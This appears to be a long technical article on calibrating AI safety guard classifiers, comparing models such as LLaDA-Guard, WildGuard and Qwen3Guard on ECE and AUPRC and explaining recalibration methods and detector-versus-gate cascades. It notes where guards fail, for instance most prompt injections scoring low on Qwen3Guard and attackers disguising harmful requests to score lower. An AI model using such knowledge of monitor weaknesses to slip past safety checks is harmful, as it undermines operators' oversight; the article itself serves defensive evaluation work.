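Most guards read the text and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text is under each label. It is built on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words around them. The guard hides about 15% of the text and measures how well it can predict the missing words when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. It averages three random choices of hidden words for each label and scales the result up to the full text. The logit is the difference:

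z = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

If the two log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the logit is 2 and the score is σ(2), or about 0.88. When judging a response, the guard hides words in the response but not in the prompt. In the test with the 250 harmless responses, the guard's share of unsafe verdicts rose by only 6 percentage points.

If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, then by Bayes' rule σ(z) is the probability that the text is unsafe. For a base rate of π, the correct logit is z + ln(π / (1 − π)). On the imaginary traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, this lowers the logit by 6.9, and the text that scored 0.88 would have a 0.7% probability of being unsafe. So even a perfect version of this guard would need an adjustment before an operator could read its scores as probabilities on real traffic.

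The next table shows results for seven of the 13 guards. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items. The published ECE average also includes PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The last column gives the ECE average without PHTest, so that it covers the same six datasets.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE with PHTest | ECE without PHTest |
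|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.927 | 0.800 | 0.166 | 0.136 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 | 0.823 | 0.118 | 0.089 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.220 |

Qwen3Guard 8B had the best ranking quality of all 13 guards but only the eighth-best ECE. Llama Guard 3 had the second-best ECE but a much lower AUPRC. LLaDA-Guard had the best ECE and almost the same AUPRC as WildGuard. However, half of its calibration advantage over WildGuard comes from PHTest.

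Poor calibration lowered Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. The guard had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 (0.689 against 0.775). An AUPRC of 0.898 is possible only if some threshold gives an F1 of at least about 0.75, so the low F1 came from the 0.5 threshold, not the ranking. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe, and this probably pushed its scores up.

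ShieldGemma 2B erred in the other direction. On responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, its AUPRC was 0.909 but its F1 was 0.262. If every flag was correct, that F1 corresponds to a recall of 15%. Most of the harmful responses scored below 0.5, though they generally ranked above the harmless ones.

LLaDA-Guard's developers ran the comparison themselves and did not isolate what improved the calibration. They tested a version with the same weights that predicts the verdict word directly. Its AUPRC across five datasets was 0.889, compared with 0.916 for the full method, but they report no ECE for it. The better calibration could therefore come from the underlying model or the training data rather than the method. The method also needs six passes over the text (two labels times three sets of hidden words), while an ordinary guard needs one.

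ECE values from different studies are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues and Lek and colleagues both tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, ToxicChat, XSTest and BeaverTails. The earlier study found a higher ECE for all eight pairs of guard and dataset, including 0.198 versus 0.080 for WildGuard on ToxicChat. Differences in the instructions to the guards, the test items or the bins could have contributed.

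### The same classifier on different data

Vendors of some newer products explicitly promise calibration. Typesafe AI, for example, advertises well-calibrated probabilities from Jev, a model that returns a score for a decision instead of writing text. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested Jev and several similar models in October 2026, along with the smallest Qwen3Guard and a simple linear classifier trained separately on labeled examples from each dataset.

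| Test set | Measure | Jev | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful prompts) | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| | ECE | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| Aegis (harmful prompts) | AUROC | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| | ECE | 0.183 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| S-Labs (prompt injections) | AUROC | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| | ECE | 0.185 | 0.474 | 0.087 |
| ATBench (unsafe actions by AI agents) | AUROC | 0.768 | – | 0.882 |
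| | ECE | 0.076 | – | 0.151 |

Jev's scores were close to probabilities on WildGuardMix but not on Aegis, although its ranking was nearly as good on Aegis. If Jev were calibrated, fewer than 15% of the texts with scores below 0.15 would be harmful. The actual share was 3.3% on WildGuardMix and 20.8% on Aegis. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was much lower on ATBench than on Aegis, even though its ranking was much worse on ATBench.

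The most extreme case is Qwen3Guard on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. It had an AUROC of 0.968 and an ECE of 0.474. Half of the 1,050 test prompts were injections, and the published error rates imply that about 92% of the injections scored below 0.15. The low scores are understandable because the guard learned to detect harmful content, which an injection need not contain. But the injections usually scored higher than the harmless prompts. With the same scores and a threshold chosen on labeled examples, the guard would have blocked about 84% of the injections and allowed 94% of the harmless prompts.

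The linear classifier ranked the two sets of harmful prompts about as well as the other models. Its ECE was low on both, probably because it had 2,000 labeled examples from each. On ATBench, where it had only 500, its ECE was 0.151. A general-purpose score cannot be calibrated for all of these datasets, because they have different definitions of harm and different base rates.

### Low calibration error with many missed harms

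In the July 2026 benchmark, Hu tested four dedicated guards as well as OLMo-2-7B, which had a low ECE but missed many harms. Hu tested the guards on six of the seven datasets, leaving out one about everyday moral judgments.

| Model | False positive rate | Share of harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
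| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

All four guards were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model and raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are texts it was not meant to flag. The results for Aegis and WildGuard may be too favorable because each model's training data overlaps with one of the test sets.

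Hu also asked the six general-purpose models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probability of the chosen answer (0.040 instead of 0.127 for OLMo, for example). But for all six, the stated confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, so a developer who picked the signal with the lower ECE would have picked the worse one for choosing items for human review.

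### A reasoning model with better calibration

Hu's result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B seems to conflict with the evidence that reasoning pushes scores toward 0 and 1. This model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek's R1. It reasoned before each verdict, and Hu computed its confidence from the verdict.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
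| Accuracy | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| False positive rate | 84.8% | 16.5% |
| Share of harmful items missed | 7.7% | 20.8% |
| ECE | 0.368 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement in ECE probably comes from the higher accuracy. If all of a model's scores were 0 or 1, its confidence would always be 100% and its ECE would equal its error rate. The original model's ECE was 79% of its error rate. At the same proportion, the distilled model's lower error rate would have given an ECE of 0.147. Its actual ECE was 0.109, so its confidence was also somewhat more realistic, and its scores cannot all have been 0 or 1.

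The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also a weak baseline. Hu asked it to choose between option A, to flag an item, and option B, not to flag it. When Hu swapped the letters, the model's false positive rate fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest and from 68% to 36% on WildGuard's prompts. Much of its apparent overconfidence about harm was therefore a preference for the letter A. Hu did not repeat this test with the distilled model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from losing that preference.

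The result is compatible with the experiment by Chegini and colleagues, in which reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at a strict limit on the false positive rate. Fewer errors can reduce the ECE even if the remaining errors have extreme scores, and a few harmless texts with extreme scores are enough to sharply reduce recall when the false positive rate is limited to 1%. Hu did not measure recall at such a limit. The distilled model also differs from the original in both its weights and its use of reasoning, and Hu ran it only once.

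Hu did not test R1 itself, so this comparison cannot show whether the student inherited its calibration from R1. The smallest of the three Qwen3Guard models had a lower AUPRC and a higher ECE than the largest, but they are different sizes of the same model rather than a teacher and its student. Neither Lee and colleagues nor da Cruz Filho and colleagues report both AUPRC and ECE for a safety teacher and its student, so the direct evidence on how distillation affects calibration comes from other tasks.

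## Can poor calibration be repaired?

A developer can usually repair poor calibration with a few hundred labeled texts and a formula with one or two parameters, if the labeled texts resemble the traffic. The repair often fails on other kinds of text, and it rarely improves the ranking. Many guards need this repair. Those that Lek and colleagues tested had average ECEs between 0.09 and 0.26.

### Temperature scaling

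Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T:

q = σ(z / T)

Here z is the classifier's logit and q is the corrected score. A T above 1 pulls the scores toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them toward 0 and 1. The developer collects labeled texts that the classifier did not train on, records the logits, and finds the T that minimizes the negative log-likelihood. Training texts would give too low a T, because a classifier is usually more accurate on them than on new texts.

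For the 20 prompts in the section on measurement, the best T is about 3.36. The scores of 0.99, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.01 become 0.80, 0.63, 0.42 and 0.20, close to the actual shares of harmful prompts, which are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The ECE falls from 0.195 to 0.013, although it would be higher on new prompts.

Dividing all logits by T doesn't change the order of the texts, because the larger of two logits stays larger. It also doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, because a score is above 0.5 exactly when its logit is positive, and dividing by a positive number preserves the sign. Decisions at other thresholds can change. With T = 4, classifier B from the first section becomes identical to classifier A, so a threshold of 0.9 flags one group of prompts instead of two.

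*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared several corrections on image and document classifiers. Temperature scaling was often the most effective, despite having only one parameter.

### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling also shifts the logits:

q = σ(a × z + b)

The developer chooses a and b in the same way as T. The order of the scores stays the same as long as a is positive, but decisions at 0.5 can change, because the corrected score passes 0.5 where z = −b/a. The shift helps when a classifier's scores are too low or too high overall. ShieldGemma 2B, for example, ranked one set of responses well but scored most of the harmful ones below 0.5, and no temperature could have moved those scores above 0.5.

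Sometimes the developer knows the shift without labeled data. A weight of w on harmful training examples adds ln w to the best student's logits, so the correction is q = σ(z − ln w). With w = 12, a score of 0.57 becomes 0.10. If each category of harm has its own weight, the developer should correct each category before taking the highest score. In the earlier example, this changes the self-harm prompt's score from 0.49 to 0.10 and the fraud prompt's score from 0.43 to 0.20, so the fraud prompt, which is riskier, now ranks first. A real student only approximates the best score for its weighted loss, so fitting a and b on labeled texts is safer when such texts exist.

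Beta calibration has three parameters. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that act as judges, lists it as a more flexible alternative to temperature and Platt scaling. Its formula uses the original score s:

q = σ(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c)

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling, because ln s − ln(1 − s) is the logit of s. If they differ, a mostly controls the low scores and b the high ones. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76 but a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01, which would suit a guard that is overconfident only about harm. The order of the scores stays the same if neither a nor b is negative and at least one is positive. A score of exactly 0 or 1 makes one logarithm infinite, so it is better to compute both logarithms from the logit.

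### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function f to the labeled texts without assuming a formula for it. It chooses the f that minimizes the sum of (f(s) − y)², where s is a text's score and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The usual algorithm sorts the texts by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the larger share of harmful texts.

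Suppose six texts, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second text has a higher label than the third, so the algorithm merges them into a group with an average of 0.5. This average is still higher than the fourth text's label, so the fourth joins the group and the average falls to 1/3. The corrected scores are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. In the example, the corrected score of 1 is based on only two texts.

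Isotonic regression also creates ties. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the function as a series of flat steps, and all texts on the same step get the same score. Six different scores have become three, so an operator can no longer place a threshold between the two highest-scoring texts. This can be a serious problem for a classifier that must keep its false positive rate very low. The operator can avoid this by using the corrected score as the probability and the original logit for ranking.

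### Corrections that need no labeled data

Contextual calibration needs only one extra run of the guard. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, records its logit z₀, and subtracts that from every other logit:

q = σ(z − z₀)

One way to repair calibration assumes that a guard should give "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability when there is nothing to judge, so any difference must be bias. Correcting for this bias keeps the scores in the same order but can change decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

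Contextual calibration is questionable for safety classifiers because it treats a model's output on an empty prompt as bias, even though an empty prompt is harmless. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is sensible. Correcting for this supposed bias adds 5.3 to the unsafe logit of every prompt, which raises an unsafe probability of 0.01 to 0.67.

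Batch calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, instead subtracts the logit of the average score over a batch of unlabeled texts. This works best when about half of the batch is harmful. On the imaginary traffic, where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a calibrated classifier has an average score of 0.001. Batch calibration would add 6.9 to its logits, so a prompt with a 0.1% risk would score 0.5.

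### Correcting for a different base rate

A classifier calibrated on a benchmark will overestimate risk on traffic where harm is rarer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. The correction replaces the old base-rate odds with the new ones:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

This adds the same number to every text's logit, so the order of the texts does not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, recommends the same shift.

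Suppose the classifier is calibrated on data that is half harmful, so the old base-rate odds are 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. In the hypothetical traffic, 0.1% is harmful, so the base-rate odds are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001001. The new odds are 99 × 0.001001 = 0.099, and the probability is 0.099 / 1.099, or about 9%.

| Score on half-harmful data | Probability of harm on the imaginary traffic |
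|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

Most of the useful differences are now among scores between 0.99 and 1, so the developer should apply the correction to exact logits, not to rounded scores.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless texts have changed, not the kinds of text in each group. Benchmarks often break this assumption because their harmless texts look unusually dangerous. If everyday harmless prompts score around 0.99 only a tenth as often as the benchmark's harmless prompts do, a prompt that scores 0.99 has about a 50% chance of being harmful, rather than 9%. Attackers can also break the assumption by disguising harmful requests so that they score lower.

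The operator also has to estimate the new base rate. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only about ten harmful ones, and the count could easily be seven or thirteen by chance. If the true base rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the 9% would become 17%.

The mix of topics can also change while the risk of any given text stays the same, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* calls covariate shift. The developer can then give more weight to the labeled texts that resemble the new traffic, but only if the labeled set covers every kind of text in that traffic. If the policy changes, neither method works, and the developer needs new labels.

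### Results for guard models and general-purpose models

In their 2024 audit, Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature for each guard on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. For contextual calibration, they used a single space as the content-free input. The table gives the average ECE over seven sets of prompts.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
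|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration very little, and the averages overstate its benefit because they include XSTest. Without XSTest, it lowered the average ECE of three guards and raised that of the other three, never by more than 0.01.

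Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts, since it helped every guard except WildGuard. But two of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts, and any correction that raises all the scores will lower the ECE there. On the five mixed sets, contextual calibration improved the average ECE for only two guards, Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis-Guard. The latter was the only guard to classify a blank prompt as unsafe, with a probability of 71%, so it had a bias to correct.

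Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by 0.005 to 0.033, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method fully corrects poor calibration.

Temperature scaling helped more when the labelled examples came from the same dataset as the test data. When the researchers fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts fell from 0.286 to 0.199. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 0.260. Llama Guard 2 and 3 also improved more with the WildGuardMix examples than with XSTest, on both prompts and responses.

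An ECE of 0.199 is still poor, partly because temperature scaling adjusts "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts in the same way. Based on the published error rates, Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on these prompts were right about 93% of the time, but its "safe" verdicts only 67%. A temperature that lowers confidence enough for the "safe" verdicts can lower it too much for the "unsafe" ones. Platt scaling could correct the two separately to some extent, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

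In July 2026, Hu got much larger improvements by fitting one temperature per model. Hu randomly split the pooled items of the seven benchmarks in half, fitted the temperature on one half and measured ECE on the other, then averaged the results over 20 such splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
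| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. However, these are general-purpose models, and Hu did not apply the correction to the four dedicated guards. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the test does not show how a temperature would perform on new data. Pooling may also hide some of the remaining error, because a model that is overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on another can have a low ECE overall.

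The corrected models make the same mistakes as before, but their confidence is now closer to their accuracy.

### Does a repair last on new data?

Guo and colleagues assume that the labeled texts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Safety classifiers often lack that guarantee because users, attackers and products change.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to build calibration into training instead. In October 2026, they fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, most of them in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each version of a case, they computed r, the average probability that the model gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. An extra term in the loss then penalized any confidence c that was far from r:

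calibration loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The penalty is twice as large for overconfidence as for underconfidence, and it is zero for gaps of up to 0.05. If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but assigns the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the first term is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05)², or 0.018.

The researchers tested the result on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data. They also tried corrections after training, including temperature scaling and Thermometer, a small extra model that predicts a suitable temperature. They fitted both on their own data and applied them unchanged to the new benchmarks.

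| Method | ECE on ATBench | ECE on PolicyGuardBench | ECE on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.098 |
| Thermometer | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Calibration loss | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the new benchmarks, but average ECE was 0.185 with it and 0.079 with the calibration loss. The comparison may not be exact. F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 66.8 without calibration and 64.7 with temperature scaling, but temperature scaling cannot change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so those two results probably come from different training runs.

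Pham and colleagues then tested whether a threshold would carry over. The guard decided a case only if its confidence was above the threshold, and passed the rest to a human or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of cases the guard decided. The researchers set each threshold on their own development data, aiming for at least 80% coverage.

| Benchmark | Coverage without calibration loss | Coverage with it | F1 on decided cases without it | F1 on decided cases with it |
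|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

The calibration loss kept coverage close to the target. Without it, the guard would have sent about 60% of cases to reviewers instead of the planned 20%.

The version without the loss decided only the easiest cases, so its higher F1 does not show that its confidence was better at identifying errors. Comparing the two versions at the same coverage would have shown whether it was. An operator who wants 80% coverage can get it without calibration by setting the threshold so that 80% of recent unlabeled traffic scores above it, but the error rate among the decided cases would still be unknown.

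A small number of new labels may restore most of the lost calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result by Li and Yang that 50 labeled examples from the new data can be enough. Where harmful prompts are rare, a random sample of 50 would probably contain none, so the developer would have to select harmful examples deliberately and then correct for the base rate.

### Predicting when a guard is wrong

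Some operators cannot label their traffic because privacy rules forbid staff from reading it, and some guards return only a verdict. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses both problems with a second model, which reads the text and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. Unlike the formulas above, this model can improve the ranking because it takes new information from the text.

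In October 2026, the researchers tested the method on three guards and 13 public datasets. They trained on 12 datasets at a time and tested on the remaining one. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, the best-ranking of their models that return probabilities. The AUROC here measures how well the model's scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | AUROC of the second model | ECE of the second model |
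|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 0.766 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 0.732 | 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 0.781 | 0.206 |

The scores were useful for ranking verdicts on unfamiliar data but were poor probabilities. With the best second model for each guard, an operator could have kept 38% to 52% of verdicts at a 15% error rate, but finding the score cutoff for that error rate requires labels. Faulkner and colleagues warn against using the scores to estimate a guard's accuracy on real traffic. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the training datasets but published results only for the uncorrected probabilities.

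GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, judged the verdicts more accurately after seeing ten examples. It was right about 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, compared with 58% for always trusting the guard. GPT-5.4 may be better than a 2-billion-parameter guard at recognizing harmful text, in which case the operator could ask it to classify the text directly.

### Correcting the teacher or the student

A developer who distills a classifier can correct the teacher before it labels the training data, correct the student after training, or do both.

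Correcting a teacher's calibration can improve its student's. Kim and colleagues softened the outputs of two teacher image classifiers with a temperature of 1.5 before distilling them. The overconfident part of the student's ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.085 in one pair of models and from 0.111 to 0.029 in the other. But in the first pair, the teacher's own overconfidence was only 0.012 after softening, so most of the student's remaining 0.085 had a source other than the teacher's calibration.

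Softening the teacher with a temperature has no effect when the student trains on hard labels set at a threshold of 0.5, because the teacher's verdicts, and therefore the labels, stay the same. The recipe of da Cruz Filho and colleagues uses only verdicts, so it could not benefit from softening.

Correcting the student's scores after training accounts for every source of error at once, including the teacher's labels, class weights and the student's limited capacity. It also needs no retraining. Its main limitation is that a single increasing function cannot improve the ranking. A developer who can correct only the teacher or the student should therefore correct the student if the ranking is already good. If the developer corrects both, the student's correction must come last, because retraining the student would change its scores.

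The labels used to correct the student must come from careful human review or another source independent of the teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher and a student trained on its soft labels both score 1,000 look-alike prompts at 0.7, although only 400 are harmful. Correcting the student with verdicts sampled from the teacher would leave its score at about 0.70, and correcting it with the teacher's hard labels would push the score close to 1. Independent labels would lower it to about 0.40, because only they contain evidence of the teacher's error.

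## What must a classifier do well as a detector, and what as a gate?

A detector needs high recall at a very low false positive rate, because each false alarm blocks a user. A gate has to miss almost nothing but can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. Both jobs depend on ranking quality, though at opposite ends of the ranking. Calibration matters mainly when an operator combines two models' scores or uses one model's confidence to decide when to call another.

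### The two jobs

| | Detector | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | blocks a harmless request | costs a second check |
| A miss | lets harm through | lets harm through, and no later check sees it |
| Mistakes that matter most | harmless texts near the top of the ranking | harmful texts near the bottom |
| Suitable measure | recall at a very low false positive rate | false positive rate at a very high recall |

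Both measures in the last row come from the same ROC curve, but at widely separated points. In the hypothetical traffic of one million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, recall at a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the scores of the 999 highest-scoring harmless prompts, while the false positive rate at 98% recall depends on the scores of the 20 or so lowest-scoring harmful prompts.

Some faults damage one job much more than the other. Rounding hurts a detector more than a gate, because it ties scores near 1 but keeps scores near 0 distinct. An unfamiliar type of harm hurts a gate more. Suppose that 3% of harmful prompts are of a type the classifier never saw in training, and that it scores them like harmless prompts. A detector's recall would drop from 70% to about 68%. A gate that catches all the other harmful prompts would have a recall of 97%. To reach 98%, it would have to flag a third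 of the unfamiliar prompts, and therefore a third of all harmless traffic, which gets the same scores.

### Equal AUPRC, opposite strengths

Two classifiers can have the same AUPRC even if one is useful only as a detector and the other only as a gate. In this invented example, classifiers C and D score 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and each gives every prompt one of only two scores.

| Score | C: harmful | C: harmless | D: harmful | D: harmless |
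|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Low | 40 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

C's average precision is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and D's is 1 × 100/125 = 0.80.

As a detector, C catches 60% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, while D cannot catch any without also flagging a quarter of the harmless prompts. As a gate, D forwards all the harmful prompts and a quarter of the harmless ones, while C either misses 40% of the harmful prompts or forwards everything.

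The tie exists only because half the prompts are harmful. With the same recall and false positive rates on the imaginary traffic, C would have an AUPRC of 0.60 and D would have 0.004. An operator who chose a gate by AUPRC would pick C, which would miss 400 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. AUROC, which McDermott and colleagues recommend for screening, favors D by 0.875 to 0.80 at any base rate. But an operator couldn't tell from a gap of that size that C is useless as a gate, so it is safer to measure each classifier near the threshold it will use.

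### A gate followed by a second check

Suppose a gate has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. On the imaginary traffic, it forwards 980 harmful prompts and 49,950 harmless ones, 50,930 in total. Its precision is only 1.9%, so if its flags blocked users directly, nearly all of those blocks would be mistakes.

Suppose a second check examines those 50,930 prompts, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 882 harmful prompts and raises about 500 false alarms, for a precision of 64%. The table compares this cascade with three alternatives.

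| Design | Prompts sent to the second check | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 0 | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Second check alone, on all traffic | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Gate (98% recall, 5% false positives), then second check | 50,930 | 882 | 500 | 64% |
| Stricter gate (90% recall, 1% false positives), then second check | 10,890 | 810 | 100 | 89% |

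The recall of a cascade is the gate's recall multiplied by the second check's recall on the prompts it receives, here 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. An operator can immediately catch more harmful prompts by replacing a weak second check, but no later check receives the ones the gate misses. Even a perfect second check would catch only 980 harmful prompts behind the first gate, which misses 20, and 900 behind the stricter one, which misses 100.

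The example assumes that the second check keeps its 1% false positive rate on the prompts the gate passes on, but these are harder to classify than average. In the worst case, all 9,990 harmless prompts that the second check would flag if it ran on all traffic are among the 49,950 harmless prompts that the gate passes on. The cascade would then raise 9,990 false alarms and have a precision of 8.1%. The gate would still save most of the computation, but it would not prevent any of the second check's false alarms.

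If the second check is also the model the gate was distilled from, the gate has probably learned some of its mistakes. Shared misses do no extra damage. If the gate's 20 misses are all prompts that the second check would have missed anyway, the cascade catches 900 harmful prompts instead of 882. But shared false alarms remove the main benefit to users.

A first classifier can also do both jobs at once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which only texts scoring between them go to a more expensive language model. The paper traces the general idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. The first classifier needs the strengths of a gate because it alone decides to allow texts below the lower threshold, and the strengths of a detector because it alone decides that texts above the upper threshold are harmful. Classifiers C and D would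 each fail at one of the two thresholds.

### What a gate cannot see before the answer

A gate that runs before generation receives only the prompt, but harm can depend on the answer. A question about biology or cybersecurity, for example, may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gives this as a reason to avoid a strict choice between answering and refusing.

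In October 2026, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much this matters (*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*). They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Another language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious request. Two people also labeled 1,050 responses, and the judge agreed with one of them 95% of the time and with the other 93%.

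About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label in their original datasets, but only 3.7% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs were harmful. 509 of the prompts led at least one of the seven models to give a harmful response, and only 18 led all seven to do so.

These counts limit how well any score based on the prompt alone can do, because such a score is the same whichever model answers. A gate that flagged exactly the 509 prompts that could cause harm would pass on about 3,560 pairs, of which 1,535, or 43%, are harmful. It would miss no harmful pairs and pass on only 8.5% of all pairs, which is an excellent result for a gate. A detector that flagged the same prompts would block more safe exchanges than harmful ones. A prompt score trained for one model could do better, because it could learn that model's weaknesses.

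Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompt-response pairs, then tested them with and without the response. In the test set, 3.6% of pairs were harmful, so a random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with response | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |
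| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 48% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49% | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 46% | 61% |

Every classifier did better when it could see the response, and the best one relied on the response almost entirely. From the prompt alone, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the harmful pairs, but only by flagging about 43% of all pairs. The other four caught 59% to 67%, which is far too few for a gate. However, Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds that balance precision and recall, and a gate would use a lower threshold. They also did not train any classifier on prompts alone, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of the response.

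Even when given the full response, Llama Guard 3 would perform poorly as a detector on real traffic. Its published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would fall from 75% to 7.5%.

The researchers then showed the classifiers the response in 10% increments. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their final AUPRC. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with 30%. For the other four, most of the gain came in the first 10%, probably because the opening words often show whether a model is refusing or complying.

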